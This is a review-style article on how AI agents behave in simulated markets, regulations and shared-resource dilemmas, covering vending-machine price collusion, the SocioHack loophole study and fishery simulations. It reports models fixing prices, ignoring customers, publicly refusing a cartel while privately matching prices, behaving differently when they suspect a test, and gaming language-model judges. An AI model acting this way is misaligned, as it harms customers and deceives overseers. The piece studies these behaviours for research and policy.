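The instructions reward only money, and the simulation does little to discourage improper ways of earning it. TechRepublic notes that agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automated reply and nobody intervened. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. It paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring customers' emails had no clear penalty.

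All the models had the same profit-only goal, so that goal cannot explain why some colluded and others refused. It may still make collusion more common. To measure this effect, researchers would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to obey competition law.

### Do the models know it is only a simulation?

One objection to the vending-machine results is that the models often realise they are in a simulation. Fixing prices in a game harms no real customers, so a model might collude there but refuse to for a real business. Some of their reasoning fits this. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 justified one agreement by noting that the simulation allowed it to message competitors.

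TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. A model that violates competition law only when it believes nothing is at stake is safe only if it never mistakes a real business for a test.

Awareness of the simulation doesn't always make a model more willing to collude. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down an agreement, reasoning that the simulation might punish it. The results could therefore overstate or understate what the same model would do in a real business. In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but considered it later in the same run.

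The objection is weaker for the experiments in which the agents exchanged no messages. Fish and colleagues presented the task as helping a user set prices. Charging a high price without an agreement is usually legal, so a model would have little reason to avoid it in a real market.

### Speed, partners and written agreements

When Lee's Claude agents were the only sellers in the market, they settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods. If sellers set prices once an hour, that takes less than a day, compared with 97 years for Q-learners in a typical setting. So the argument that algorithms learn too slowly to collude in practice doesn't apply to language models.

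Language models also depend less on a familiar partner. Re-paired Q-learners lost most of their collusion when they could no longer learn, because each had adapted to the rival it trained with. The Gemini and Claude sellers had no shared training, yet together they captured 92% of the monopoly's extra profit. A new competitor that uses another company's model may therefore do little to lower prices, although Lee's other combinations show that this depends on the model. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that collusion can also persist in other kinds of work. Agents that had started approving each other's work without checking it often continued after the reward stopped or a new partner arrived, as long as they kept their memories.

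Q-learners in the standard market can coordinate only tacitly, by responding to prices. Language models can also make explicit agreements, and the same model may refuse an agreement but still coordinate tacitly. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 once answered an invitation to join a cartel by writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

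For a competition authority, explicit agreements between language models are easier to deal with than the silent coordination of Q-learners, because the models' emails are the kind of evidence investigators already look for. If the models only match prices, the authority may still find their written plans. Lee's sellers often wrote about cooperation and collusion without exchanging a message. Such plans can point to a motive, but a model's stated reasons need not be the real cause of its behaviour.

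## Can trained agents find loopholes in written regulations?

A loophole lets people defeat a rule while obeying every word of it, unlike price fixing, which breaks the law. The high earners in the AI Economist found a loophole in a tax schedule by moving income between years. But most regulations are written in prose, so an agent has to be able to read to look for loopholes in them.

Liu and colleagues trained language models to plan within SocioHack, their collection of 72 simulated rule systems. In the systems based on real regulations, the main trained model rediscovered most of the loopholes that lawmakers or regulators later moved to close. Search without training found somewhat fewer. This is strong evidence that language models can find loopholes, but weaker evidence that training makes them better at it.

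### One learner and a rule-maker that patches

The learner is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized language model. Its prompt contains a regulation, a role, a list of what gains or loses points, and a request for a plan that scores well, with no mention of loopholes. In the social-media environment, for example, the learner gains 1 point per 1,000 views, and loses 10 if the platform removes a post and 100 if it suspends the account.

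Each round of training has five steps:

1. The learner writes six plans in plain language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list. It then works out the consequences from a written description of the environment and adds up the points. The learner sees neither the list nor the description.
3. A plan that violates an earlier patch earns no reward. Any other valid plan earns 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus its rank among the valid plans on a scale from 0 to 1.
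4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a patch, a new rule that forbids it. The learner sees the patch in the next round.

Suppose the best score so far is 100. One plan violates a patch and earns 0, and three valid plans score 150, 80 and 40. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the valid plans earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the average over all four plans is 0.875. Training makes the plans that scored 150 and 80 more likely, because their rewards are above average, and makes the other two less likely. Once a patch forbids the winning plan, repeating it earns no reward, so the learner has to find another.

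SocioHack has only one learner, with no competitors. The rule-maker, Gemini, patches the rules but doesn't learn, because its weights never change. The set-up resembles a tax adviser facing a legislature that amends the law after every scheme, rather than a market full of agents or the two-level training of the AI Economist.

### Rediscovering real amendments

One of the 32 environments based on real regulations covers the US rule on when company insiders may trade shares. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new firm that then files for bankruptcy. Liu and colleagues removed later amendments from the regulations and counted how many matched an exploit the model found.

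Another 20 environments are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, set in invented worlds such as a magical academy. The researchers compared training with three kinds of search that leave the model's weights unchanged, each with the same budget of 60 plans per environment:

| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
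|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once, without feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters high-scoring plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

For a real regulation with ten later amendments, the trained model would find strategies matching about six of them, and the other methods would match four or five. Of the strategies the trained model found, 90.85% matched a real amendment, compared with 79–84% for the other methods.

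Training was not the best method in the synthetic or fictional environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that planted loopholes leave little to find after the first success, whereas real regulations have several weaknesses, so a model that keeps adapting does better. This explanation is plausible, but training did best only on real regulations, where the model might remember the answers.

Four other models, trained the same way, recovered 46–52% of the real amendments. The ability is therefore not limited to one model, though these figures alone don't show how much the training contributed.

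The scoring also favours broad plans. The first exploit found in each real regulation already matched 44% of the amendments on average. In the airline environment, the learner plays a traveller who wants the cheapest fare. One of its plans used hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller going from A to B books a flight from A to C that stops in B, because it can cost less than a flight from A to B, and leaves at the stop.

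The plan also recommended taking only carry-on luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments. But any careful customer compares surcharges, and a plan that lists many tricks can get credit for many loopholes without explaining any of them well. In a separate, longer run of the same environment, 65 exploits together matched only seven of the ten amendments, so results for a single regulation can vary considerably.

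### Drug patents

The drug-patent environment is easier to check because the real amendments are public. Under the US Hatch–Waxman Act, a drug's original manufacturer can delay approval of a generic version by up to 30 months by filing a patent lawsuit against the company applying to sell it. Manufacturers used to delay the same application several times by suing over additional patents. Two delays in a row could keep a generic off the market for five years.

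Liu and colleagues compared the order of the patches in the simulation with the history of the law:

| Patches, in order | What happened in reality |
|---|---|
| Allow only one 30-month delay per application | Congress enacted this in 2003 |
| Limit payments to generic companies for delaying their products | In 2013, the Supreme Court allowed challenges to such payments under competition law |
| Limit lawsuits per drug, extra protection for reformulated drugs, and switching patients to a new version to avoid generic competition | Bills in Congress propose measures of this kind, but none had passed as of 2026 |

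The simulation reproduced a familiar pattern, in which closing one way of delaying generics makes the next one more attractive. The result is much weaker evidence that the model can predict reforms. Three steps would be in the right order by chance one time in six, and Liu and colleagues describe the match as a tendency rather than a guarantee. The first two reforms were many years old when Qwen3 was trained, and the third had been publicly discussed, so its training data may have covered all three. Gemini also wrote the patches, so their resemblance to real legislation may partly reflect the drug law in Gemini's training data.

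### Why larger penalties hardly helped

An obvious response to exploitation is to raise the penalties. Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative item in the scoring by a factor λ and left the gains unchanged:

score = gains − λ × penalties

They tried six values of λ from 0 to 20. At 20, the penalty for a suspended social-media account is 2,000 points instead of 100. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the share of amendments recovered stayed roughly level. The model still found most of the loopholes at the highest setting.

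One likely reason is that a plan that complies with the text rarely triggers a penalty. Suppose a loophole earns 300 points with a 1% risk of suspension, and an open violation earns 400 with a 50% risk. At the normal penalty of 100 points, the violation is worth more on average, 350 points against 299. At 20 times that penalty, the violation loses 600 points on average while the loophole still earns 280, so the loophole becomes the better choice.

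The reward formula may also have weakened the effect of larger penalties. Because the reward depends on rank, a plan that finishes last by 10 points gets the same reward as one that finishes last by 2,000. A real company would care about the difference. The experiment therefore shows only that raising the existing penalties did little against plans that mostly avoided them, not that large fines fail to deter people.

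Changes to the training method did not stop the exploits either. In three environments, the most effective change, which made the model's choices less random, reduced the share of amendments recovered from 70% to 57%.

### Patches that close the wording

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real regulations:

| Environment | Exploits found | Patches added | Plans that passed in the last round |
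|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Exploits kept accumulating throughout the runs. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so later plans often did the same thing in more compliant-sounding language. This happened in both the drug-patent and credit-card environments.

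A school funded according to its graduation rate can raise that rate by pushing out students who are likely to fail. Banning expulsion for low marks changes only the wording of the rules, because the school can still encourage those students to transfer "for personal reasons". If the rate instead counts every student who enrolled, including those who later left, the school gains nothing by pushing anyone out.

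The patches still had some effect. Scores usually peaked early and then declined, and by the last round no plans passed in four of the five environments. But a list of 58 restrictions may also forbid a lot of legitimate business, which the researchers didn't measure. Gemini wrote all the patches, so an experienced legislator might have closed the loopholes sooner.

### Exploits that the model doesn't recognise

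When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the exploits it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It did best on plans that raised explicit legal or ethical issues. It often missed plans that relied on an unclear procedure or on how two rules interact.

The model frequently refused when the prompt told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score, even though the resulting plans also exploited loopholes. A company that screens only for harmful requests would therefore miss most of this behaviour, and would have to examine the plans to catch it.

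### Can the simulator and the judge be trusted?

Gemini works out the consequences of each plan, writes the patches and judges which exploits match a real amendment. An error in how it interprets a regulation can therefore affect all three tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested the matching on 100 pairs of exploits and amendments. Two people labelled the pairs independently and agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's labels matched the final ones on 93 pairs. One kind of error was counting a plan as a match when it only did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. This agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but not for deciding whether a particular scheme is legal.

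The simulator's readings of the plans were less reliable. Annotators accepted about 90% of them overall, but where Gemini had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted only 74%. They did not check whether the simulated consequences would follow in reality.

A trained model can also learn to exploit the judge instead of the rules. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes language-model judges that accept a single curly bracket as a correct answer, and models that learn to submit such text instead of solving the problem. Testing a judge in advance doesn't reliably reveal which flaws a model will learn to exploit. One judge failed many such tests but wasn't exploited during training, while a more accurate version of it was.

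To check for this in SocioHack, Liu and colleagues showed the learner's model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is reassuring, but the learner can still exploit a flaw through trial and error that its model can't predict. The matches with real amendments are better evidence that the plans target the rules.

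Memory is harder to rule out. The regulations, their loopholes and the amendments are all public, and Qwen3 may have read about them before the experiment. It recovered more than half of the amendments without any feedback, which suggests it already had much of the relevant knowledge. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model also found loopholes in the fictional worlds. But training gave it no advantage in those worlds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to find new loopholes or to recall known ones.

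A model trained only on the real regulations did better in the synthetic and fictional environments than models trained on those environments directly. It led by more than 15 percentage points at its best point in training, though choosing that point after the fact exaggerates the lead. The result suggests that the model learned a general skill, because remembering real amendments would be little help in finding a loophole planted in the rules of a magical academy.

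Liu and colleagues did not test institutional defences such as expert review, formal checking of the rules or monitoring after a rule takes effect. Courts can also reject a scheme that appears to satisfy the text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) notes that many tax schemes have enough legal support to avoid penalties but would fail in court. Some of SocioHack's exploits would probably fail in court too.

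### Testing a draft before it becomes law

Liu and colleagues propose that regulators use trained agents to run the same search on draft rules, with experts checking any loopholes they find. The team's model was far from the strongest available. Liu told *Science* that more powerful models might find more loopholes, according to ThePrint.

A mistake in Estonia's gambling tax shows what such a test could be worth. Parliament meant to tax all remote gambling, but the amended law mentioned only games of skill, not games of chance. *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the expected loss at about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, credits an AI tool built by a member of the public with flagging the error. But SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) reports that a member of parliament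 discovered it, and *From Slip-Up to Solution* describes the tool as a response to the mistake. An ordinary language model might well catch a missing word like this, so training an agent makes more sense for loopholes that depend on how several rules interact.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, searched for such combinations without using a language model as a judge. They translated parts of American, European and other law into computer code. Their program could create subsidiaries in different countries and license or transfer a patent between them. Every complete company structure earned the same revenue before tax, so large differences in profit after tax pointed to possible loopholes.

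Structures in the most profitable group used one Dutch tax provision an average of about 2.9 times, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. The search also found the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies.

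Because the rules are in code, an expert can trace which provisions a scheme uses. But translating the law into code is slow, and the program can find only loopholes that involve the laws and actions in the code. Fratrič and colleagues also had a program learn a rule for recognising avoidance. About one in six of the structures the rule flagged fell below the profit threshold that defined avoidance, which shows how a fix can restrict taxpayers who have done nothing wrong.

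Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two 2024 models the facts, goals and relevant legal text behind 36 known US tax schemes and asked for a complete strategy for each. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that worked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new.

The scheme uses an investment fund that holds two offsetting bets. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing bet for a loss of 100, and claims a loss of 90. The other investors then add money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 20%. When the fund sells the winning bet for a gain of 100, the taxpayer reports a gain of only 20. The fund has no net gain or loss, but the taxpayer can deduct a net loss of 70 from other income.

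Models of the time had more trouble finding flaws in an unfamiliar text. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers plant serious flaws in real statutes, then asked six models to review them as a parliamentary drafting office would. The best model found 10% of the flaws. Today's models are much stronger, so this figure is mainly a baseline. The test was also stricter than SocioHack, because it accepted only one answer per statute and gave no feedback.

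SocioHack can compare exploits with later amendments, but a regulator with a new draft would have no amendments to use. The regulator would have to judge each scheme on its own merits, which is much harder. In the tax study, a model's grades had a correlation of 0.89 with an expert's when it compared a single step with a known answer. For complete new schemes, the correlations for three leading models of 2025 were between 0.30 and 0.48. The same models accepted 12 to 20 of 36 deliberately broken schemes as legally arguable. Newer models may judge better, but a regulator would need to verify that before relying on one to filter the results.

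People would therefore have to do much of the checking. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to build and check each of their 36 schemes, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. At nine hours each and $1,000 an hour, examining the 64 exploits from the long drug-patent run would take 576 hours and cost about $576,000. The real cost should be lower, because many exploits share a mechanism and checking a finished plan takes less work than building one. Even $576,000 is less than Estonia stood to lose in a month.

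Experts should probably write the fixes too. In SocioHack, machine-written patches often missed the mechanism behind the loophole. Lawyers in the US House of Representatives say that correcting AI-drafted bills takes longer than drafting them (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). After each fix, the regulator could retrain the agent on the revised text and test the text on a set of ordinary, legitimate plans. If the fix blocks those plans, it is too broad.

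Companies can run the same search as soon as a draft is public. For that reason, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes but gave all 36 to researchers at the US tax authority. A regulator that tests a draft before releasing it can close the loopholes it finds before anyone builds a business on them.

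## When do agents exhaust a shared resource, and what stops them?

In SocioHack, a rule-maker answered every exploit with a new rule. People who share a fishery, a pasture or a computer network often have no such authority, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the others. Agents in simulations have repeatedly exhausted such resources, even though each would have earned more if all had taken less.

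### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double before the next month, up to the 100-ton limit.

To see the problem in miniature, suppose fishing lasts only two months, and the five fishers divide whatever is in the lake equally in the second. In the first month, each takes either 10 tons or 20. One fisher's total catch over the two months then depends on its own choice and on what the other four do:

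| The other four | It takes 10 | It takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All take 10 | 30 | 36 |
| Two take 10, two take 20 | 22 | 28 |
| All take 20 | 14 | 20 |

A fisher who takes 20 tons instead of 10 always ends up with 6 tons more, whatever the others do. But if all five take 20, each ends up with 20 tons instead of the 30 they would have had if all had taken 10. A ton left in the lake becomes two tons, but the fisher who left it gets only a fifth of those, or 0.4 tons. A fisher who owned the whole lake would get both tons, and so would wait.

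This is a social dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give a formal definition for two participants who can each cooperate or defect. Let R be what each earns if both cooperate and P what each earns if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns S and the defector T. The game is a social dilemma when

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

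The third condition means that cooperating earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. The last one covers two reasons to defect, which Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear. Greed is T > R, where exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating, and fear is P > S, where a lone cooperator does worst. The fishers have both reasons, since T (36) is more than R (30) and P (20) is more than S (14).

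If fishing continues indefinitely, even a selfish fisher can benefit from restraint, provided the others would respond to overfishing by taking more themselves. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Deep mechanism design* that such games often have several Nash equilibria, including some in which everyone conserves the stock and others in which everyone depletes it. Sellers who keep prices high for fear of a price war face similar incentives, but their cooperation harms their customers.

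### Apples, beams and territories

Earlier studies of learning agents in social dilemmas mostly used simple games where cooperating or defecting was a single choice. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues put two agents in a grid world, a small map of squares, where an agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected. Apples grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other. Hits earned no points directly, but two of them removed the other agent from the game for a while.

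After 40 million steps of deep Q-learning, the agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit kept the rival away for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they fired much less, presumably because aiming took time away from collecting. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey, and both earned a reward if both were nearby when it was caught. They hunted together more when this shared reward was larger. The same learning method therefore produced conflict or cooperation depending on the payoffs.

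Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave agents a stock of apples they could exhaust. An apple grew back faster when more apples were near it. With more than four nearby, it had a 10% chance of reappearing at each step. With one or two, the chance was 1%, and with none, it never came back during that episode.

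A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of agents on a larger map went through three phases:

- For about 900 episodes, they wandered and collected apples clumsily, and the stock stayed healthy.
- They then became efficient harvesters and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
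- From about episode 1,500, they learned to hit one another with a beam that removed an agent for 25 steps. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The apples had time to grow back because some agents were out of the game at any moment and could not harvest, not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable.

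In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did. When all the agents had beams, walled regions with a single entrance made it easier to keep others out, and incomes became more unequal. On one such map, where one region was richer than the others, the first agent that learned to exclude others kept its lead permanently.

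Exclusion also hurt the group. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent used it. But the group's average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

### Language models at the lake

GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, uses language models that were not trained on the game instead of trained agents. Five copies of a model privately choose how much fish to catch, see what everyone took and then discuss it. A run lasts up to 12 simulated months and ends early if the fish stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

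GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, the best result of the 15 models tested. Most of the others never did so, and several of the smaller ones exhausted it in the first month.

Much of the failure seems to have come from poor reasoning about the stock. When asked to choose a catch without any discussion, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. When the researchers removed the discussions, the four most successful models overused the resource 22% more.

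The most effective aid was one sentence in each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The amount is the largest catch x that the stock h can replace:

f = the largest x for which 2(h − x) ≥ h

This is half the stock, so with 60 tons in the lake, each of the five fishers can take 6. The sentence lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues based it on universalization, the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable catch, which they would otherwise have to calculate, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from moral reasoning.

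Cooperation was fragile even among copies of the best model. When a newcomer with a purely selfish goal joined four established fishers, survival fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

More capable models conserved the lake better, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents destroyed their stock by becoming more skilled. The two results are compatible because the agents in the grid world could not negotiate and first learned to harvest faster. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that greater capability may make matters worse where several AI systems compete for a resource, because each exploits opportunities more effectively.

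In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with a shared job queue, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. The dilemma is similar to overfishing, although bandwidth doesn't need to regrow as fish do, because another request may help the agent that sends it while crowding out everyone else's.

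Measuring the damage would require knowing how many jobs the system could have handled with orderly queuing. The number of rejected requests is not enough, since an agent may have sent the same job thousands of times. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Letting the fishers make laws

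In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets the fishers govern themselves. They propose laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects and vote. Laws that win a majority bind everyone in later rounds. A law can cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member.

Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short uses up its savings and then leaves the game for good. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 40 runs per condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved.

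When the lake could hold 100 units, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 56, the success rate was zero without laws and 2.5% with them.

A lake of 56 units can supply 28 per round, enough for four agents but not five. Agents responded by proposing to remove someone, but they rarely voted for it. Of all proposals, 17% had a preview that named the agent to be removed, and only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals for catch limits.

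Support for removing an agent depended heavily on the preview voters saw. When Rehm replayed one removal law with different previews, it won 8% of the votes if the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Leaving the choice of agent until later in effect let voters hide the consequences from themselves.

A reserve helped some communities survive without losing any agents. When the community started with 100 units in its treasury, eleven runs (27.5%) succeeded, and all five agents survived in ten of them. Even at the lake's lowest capacity, the community is short by only 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury could cover the gap. But the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it, and most groups failed. Extended reasoning raised success to the same 27.5%, but every community that survived this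 way lost agents.

### Paying one another to hold back

Agents can also change one another's incentives without a general law. Suppose four fishers in the two-month example take 10 tons each and the fifth is about to take 20. The fifth would gain 6 tons, and each of the others would lose 4. If each of the four promises the fifth 2 tons for taking only 10, the fifth receives 8 tons and gives up the gain of 6. Each of the others ends up with 28 tons instead of 26.

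Another method is to give every agent a stake in the others' success. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the smallest share of its reward that each agent must give the others to make cooperation worthwhile. In the lake, a fisher who takes an extra ton gains 0.6 tons overall, while each of the others loses 0.4. If every fisher divides a share of its catch equally among the other four, that share has to reach 60% before a fisher no longer gains from overfishing, which would bring them close to running a single business.

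The same paper describes earlier experiments in which agents learned what rewards to give each other. In one, an agent adjusted the rewards it gave according to how they changed the recipients' learning, which raised the giver's own reward. In another, agents exchanged rewards with their nearest neighbours, which helped the group act together.

Paying agents to hold back invites extortion. In the lake example, a fisher who threatens to take 30 tons can demand twice as much for holding back, because each of the others would lose 8 tons instead of 4 if it carried out the threat. An agent that learns from such payments may learn to appear ready to take more. Each payer would also prefer that the others pay.

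Rewards use more resources when they succeed, because more agents cooperate and earn them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner, trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to penalising the few defectors as cooperation spread.

### Contracts that move reward

A contract removes the need to trust that anyone will pay. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree in advance to transfers of reward that happen automatically under stated conditions. The fishers could agree, for example, that anyone who takes more than 10 tons must pay the others 1 ton for each extra ton. A fisher would then lose 0.4 tons for each extra ton instead of gaining 0.6, and all five would be better off signing than each taking 20 tons.

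Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is a best response from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. Learning agents may not find one, so the researchers developed a training method that led to high total rewards in several dilemmas.

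The theorem concerns the total, not how the agents divide it. If each fisher would take 20 tons without an agreement, a fisher that proposes the only contract could demand 9 tons from each of the others in exchange for signing. Each of them would still have 21 tons instead of 20, and the proposer would have 66.

Contracts also need enforcement, which is easy in a simulation because the program transfers the rewards itself. In Rehm's fishery, the laws were equally binding, but the agents voted down many that might have saved the group.

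### Punishing one another

Fishers that cannot write contracts can still penalize overfishing. If each of the four others imposes a penalty worth 2 tons on a fisher that takes 20 tons, the total penalty of 8 tons exceeds its gain of 6. Agents can learn such a system from experience by seeing which actions the group penalizes and avoiding them.

Punishing takes time or money, but everyone benefits, so each agent has a reason to leave it to others. People often punish anyway. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory studies in which participants often chose to join games where players could penalise free riders or pay to exclude them.

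The agents in Perolat and colleagues' grid world had a selfish reason to use the beam, because removing a rival left more apples for them. This was true whether the rival harvested carefully or greedily, so the conflict reduced harvesting without teaching the agents a rule about how much to take.

Agents that learn rules from public punishment can learn useless ones. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), norms with no obvious purpose helped agents learn to enforce and obey rules, and Tacchetti and colleagues add that the group benefited. One likely reason is that extra rules give agents more practice at punishing and complying. But agents that copy what the group punishes cannot tell useful rules from useless ones, so a group could perfectly enforce a ban on fishing on Tuesdays, instead of a limit on catches, and still empty the lake.

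### A learned rule for sharing out a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had a trained planner decide who gets what, then tested it on people. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner offers each player part of the pool, and the player decides how much of it to return. Returned units grow by 40%. The pool is capped at 200 units, and the game ends if it reaches zero.

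Returned units grow by a factor of 1.4, so the players must return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%, to keep the pool full. If four players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28, the 42 returned units grow to only 58.8, and the pool loses more than two-thirds of its contents in one round.

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules of the form

offer = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return / all players' last returns)

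With w = 1, every player gets an equal share, which rewards free riders. With w = 0, each player's offer is proportional to what they last returned, so a player who returns nothing once receives nothing and can't return anything for the rest of the game. A mixed rule sets w at 0.5.

Training on live participants would have taken far too long, so the researchers built substitutes. The preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes the steps:

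1. People played 537 games under a variety of rules.
2. Neural networks learned to predict how much a person would return, given the current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool. These networks became the virtual players.
3. The planner played against four virtual players and used a policy-gradient method to maximise the total that all four kept over 40 rounds.
4. New groups of people played under the finished rule.

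The planner learned to make fairly equal offers when the pool was large. When the pool was low, it favoured players who returned a lot and withheld offers from those who didn't, usually for one to five rounds. It then made each excluded player a generous offer, which often brought that player back into the exchange. These exclusions resemble a short price war, unlike the proportional rule, which works like one that never ends.

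Forty groups of people played under each rule:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional one, the best of the simple rules. The Gini index of their earnings was just over 0.2 under the learned rule and just under 0.4 under the proportional one. The learned rule's advantage was smaller on other measures. For example, it kept all four players in the game only slightly more often than the mixed rule did.

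### A simpler version that people preferred

Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates the planner. It uses the formula above with w = (pool/200)²². With 180 units in the pool, w is about 0.1, so offers are almost entirely proportional. At 190 units w is 0.32, and when the pool is full everyone is offered the same amount. Offers must not become equal until the pool is nearly full, because otherwise returning players receive too little to contribute much.

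With new participants, this formula produced about as much total income as the learned rule and shared it more equally. A retrained planner later produced more income than the formula, but again with more inequality. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. But the comparison favoured the formula, because its players had read how it worked, while those under the planner had been told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

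People might learn to exploit a forgiving planner. In a further experiment, the same groups played three games in a row. Total income rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. This is encouraging, but three games of about 27 rounds give people little time to look for weaknesses, and the virtual players had learned to imitate people rather than to exploit the planner.

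The planner also has a power that most fishing communities lack. Players can keep only what it offers them, so it in effect sets a quota that nobody can exceed. The experiment tests how to divide a resource once access is controlled, but not how to stop people from taking it without permission.

### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which the planner's objective was to win votes. One player received 10 coins per round and three others received between 2 and 10 each. All four could pay coins into a fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it. If the fund was split equally, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin paid in, the same rate of return as leaving a ton of fish in the lake.

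The researchers again trained virtual players on data from human games. These players also voted, usually for the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins. The learned rule paid people mostly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well. Players who gave less than about half got almost nothing back.

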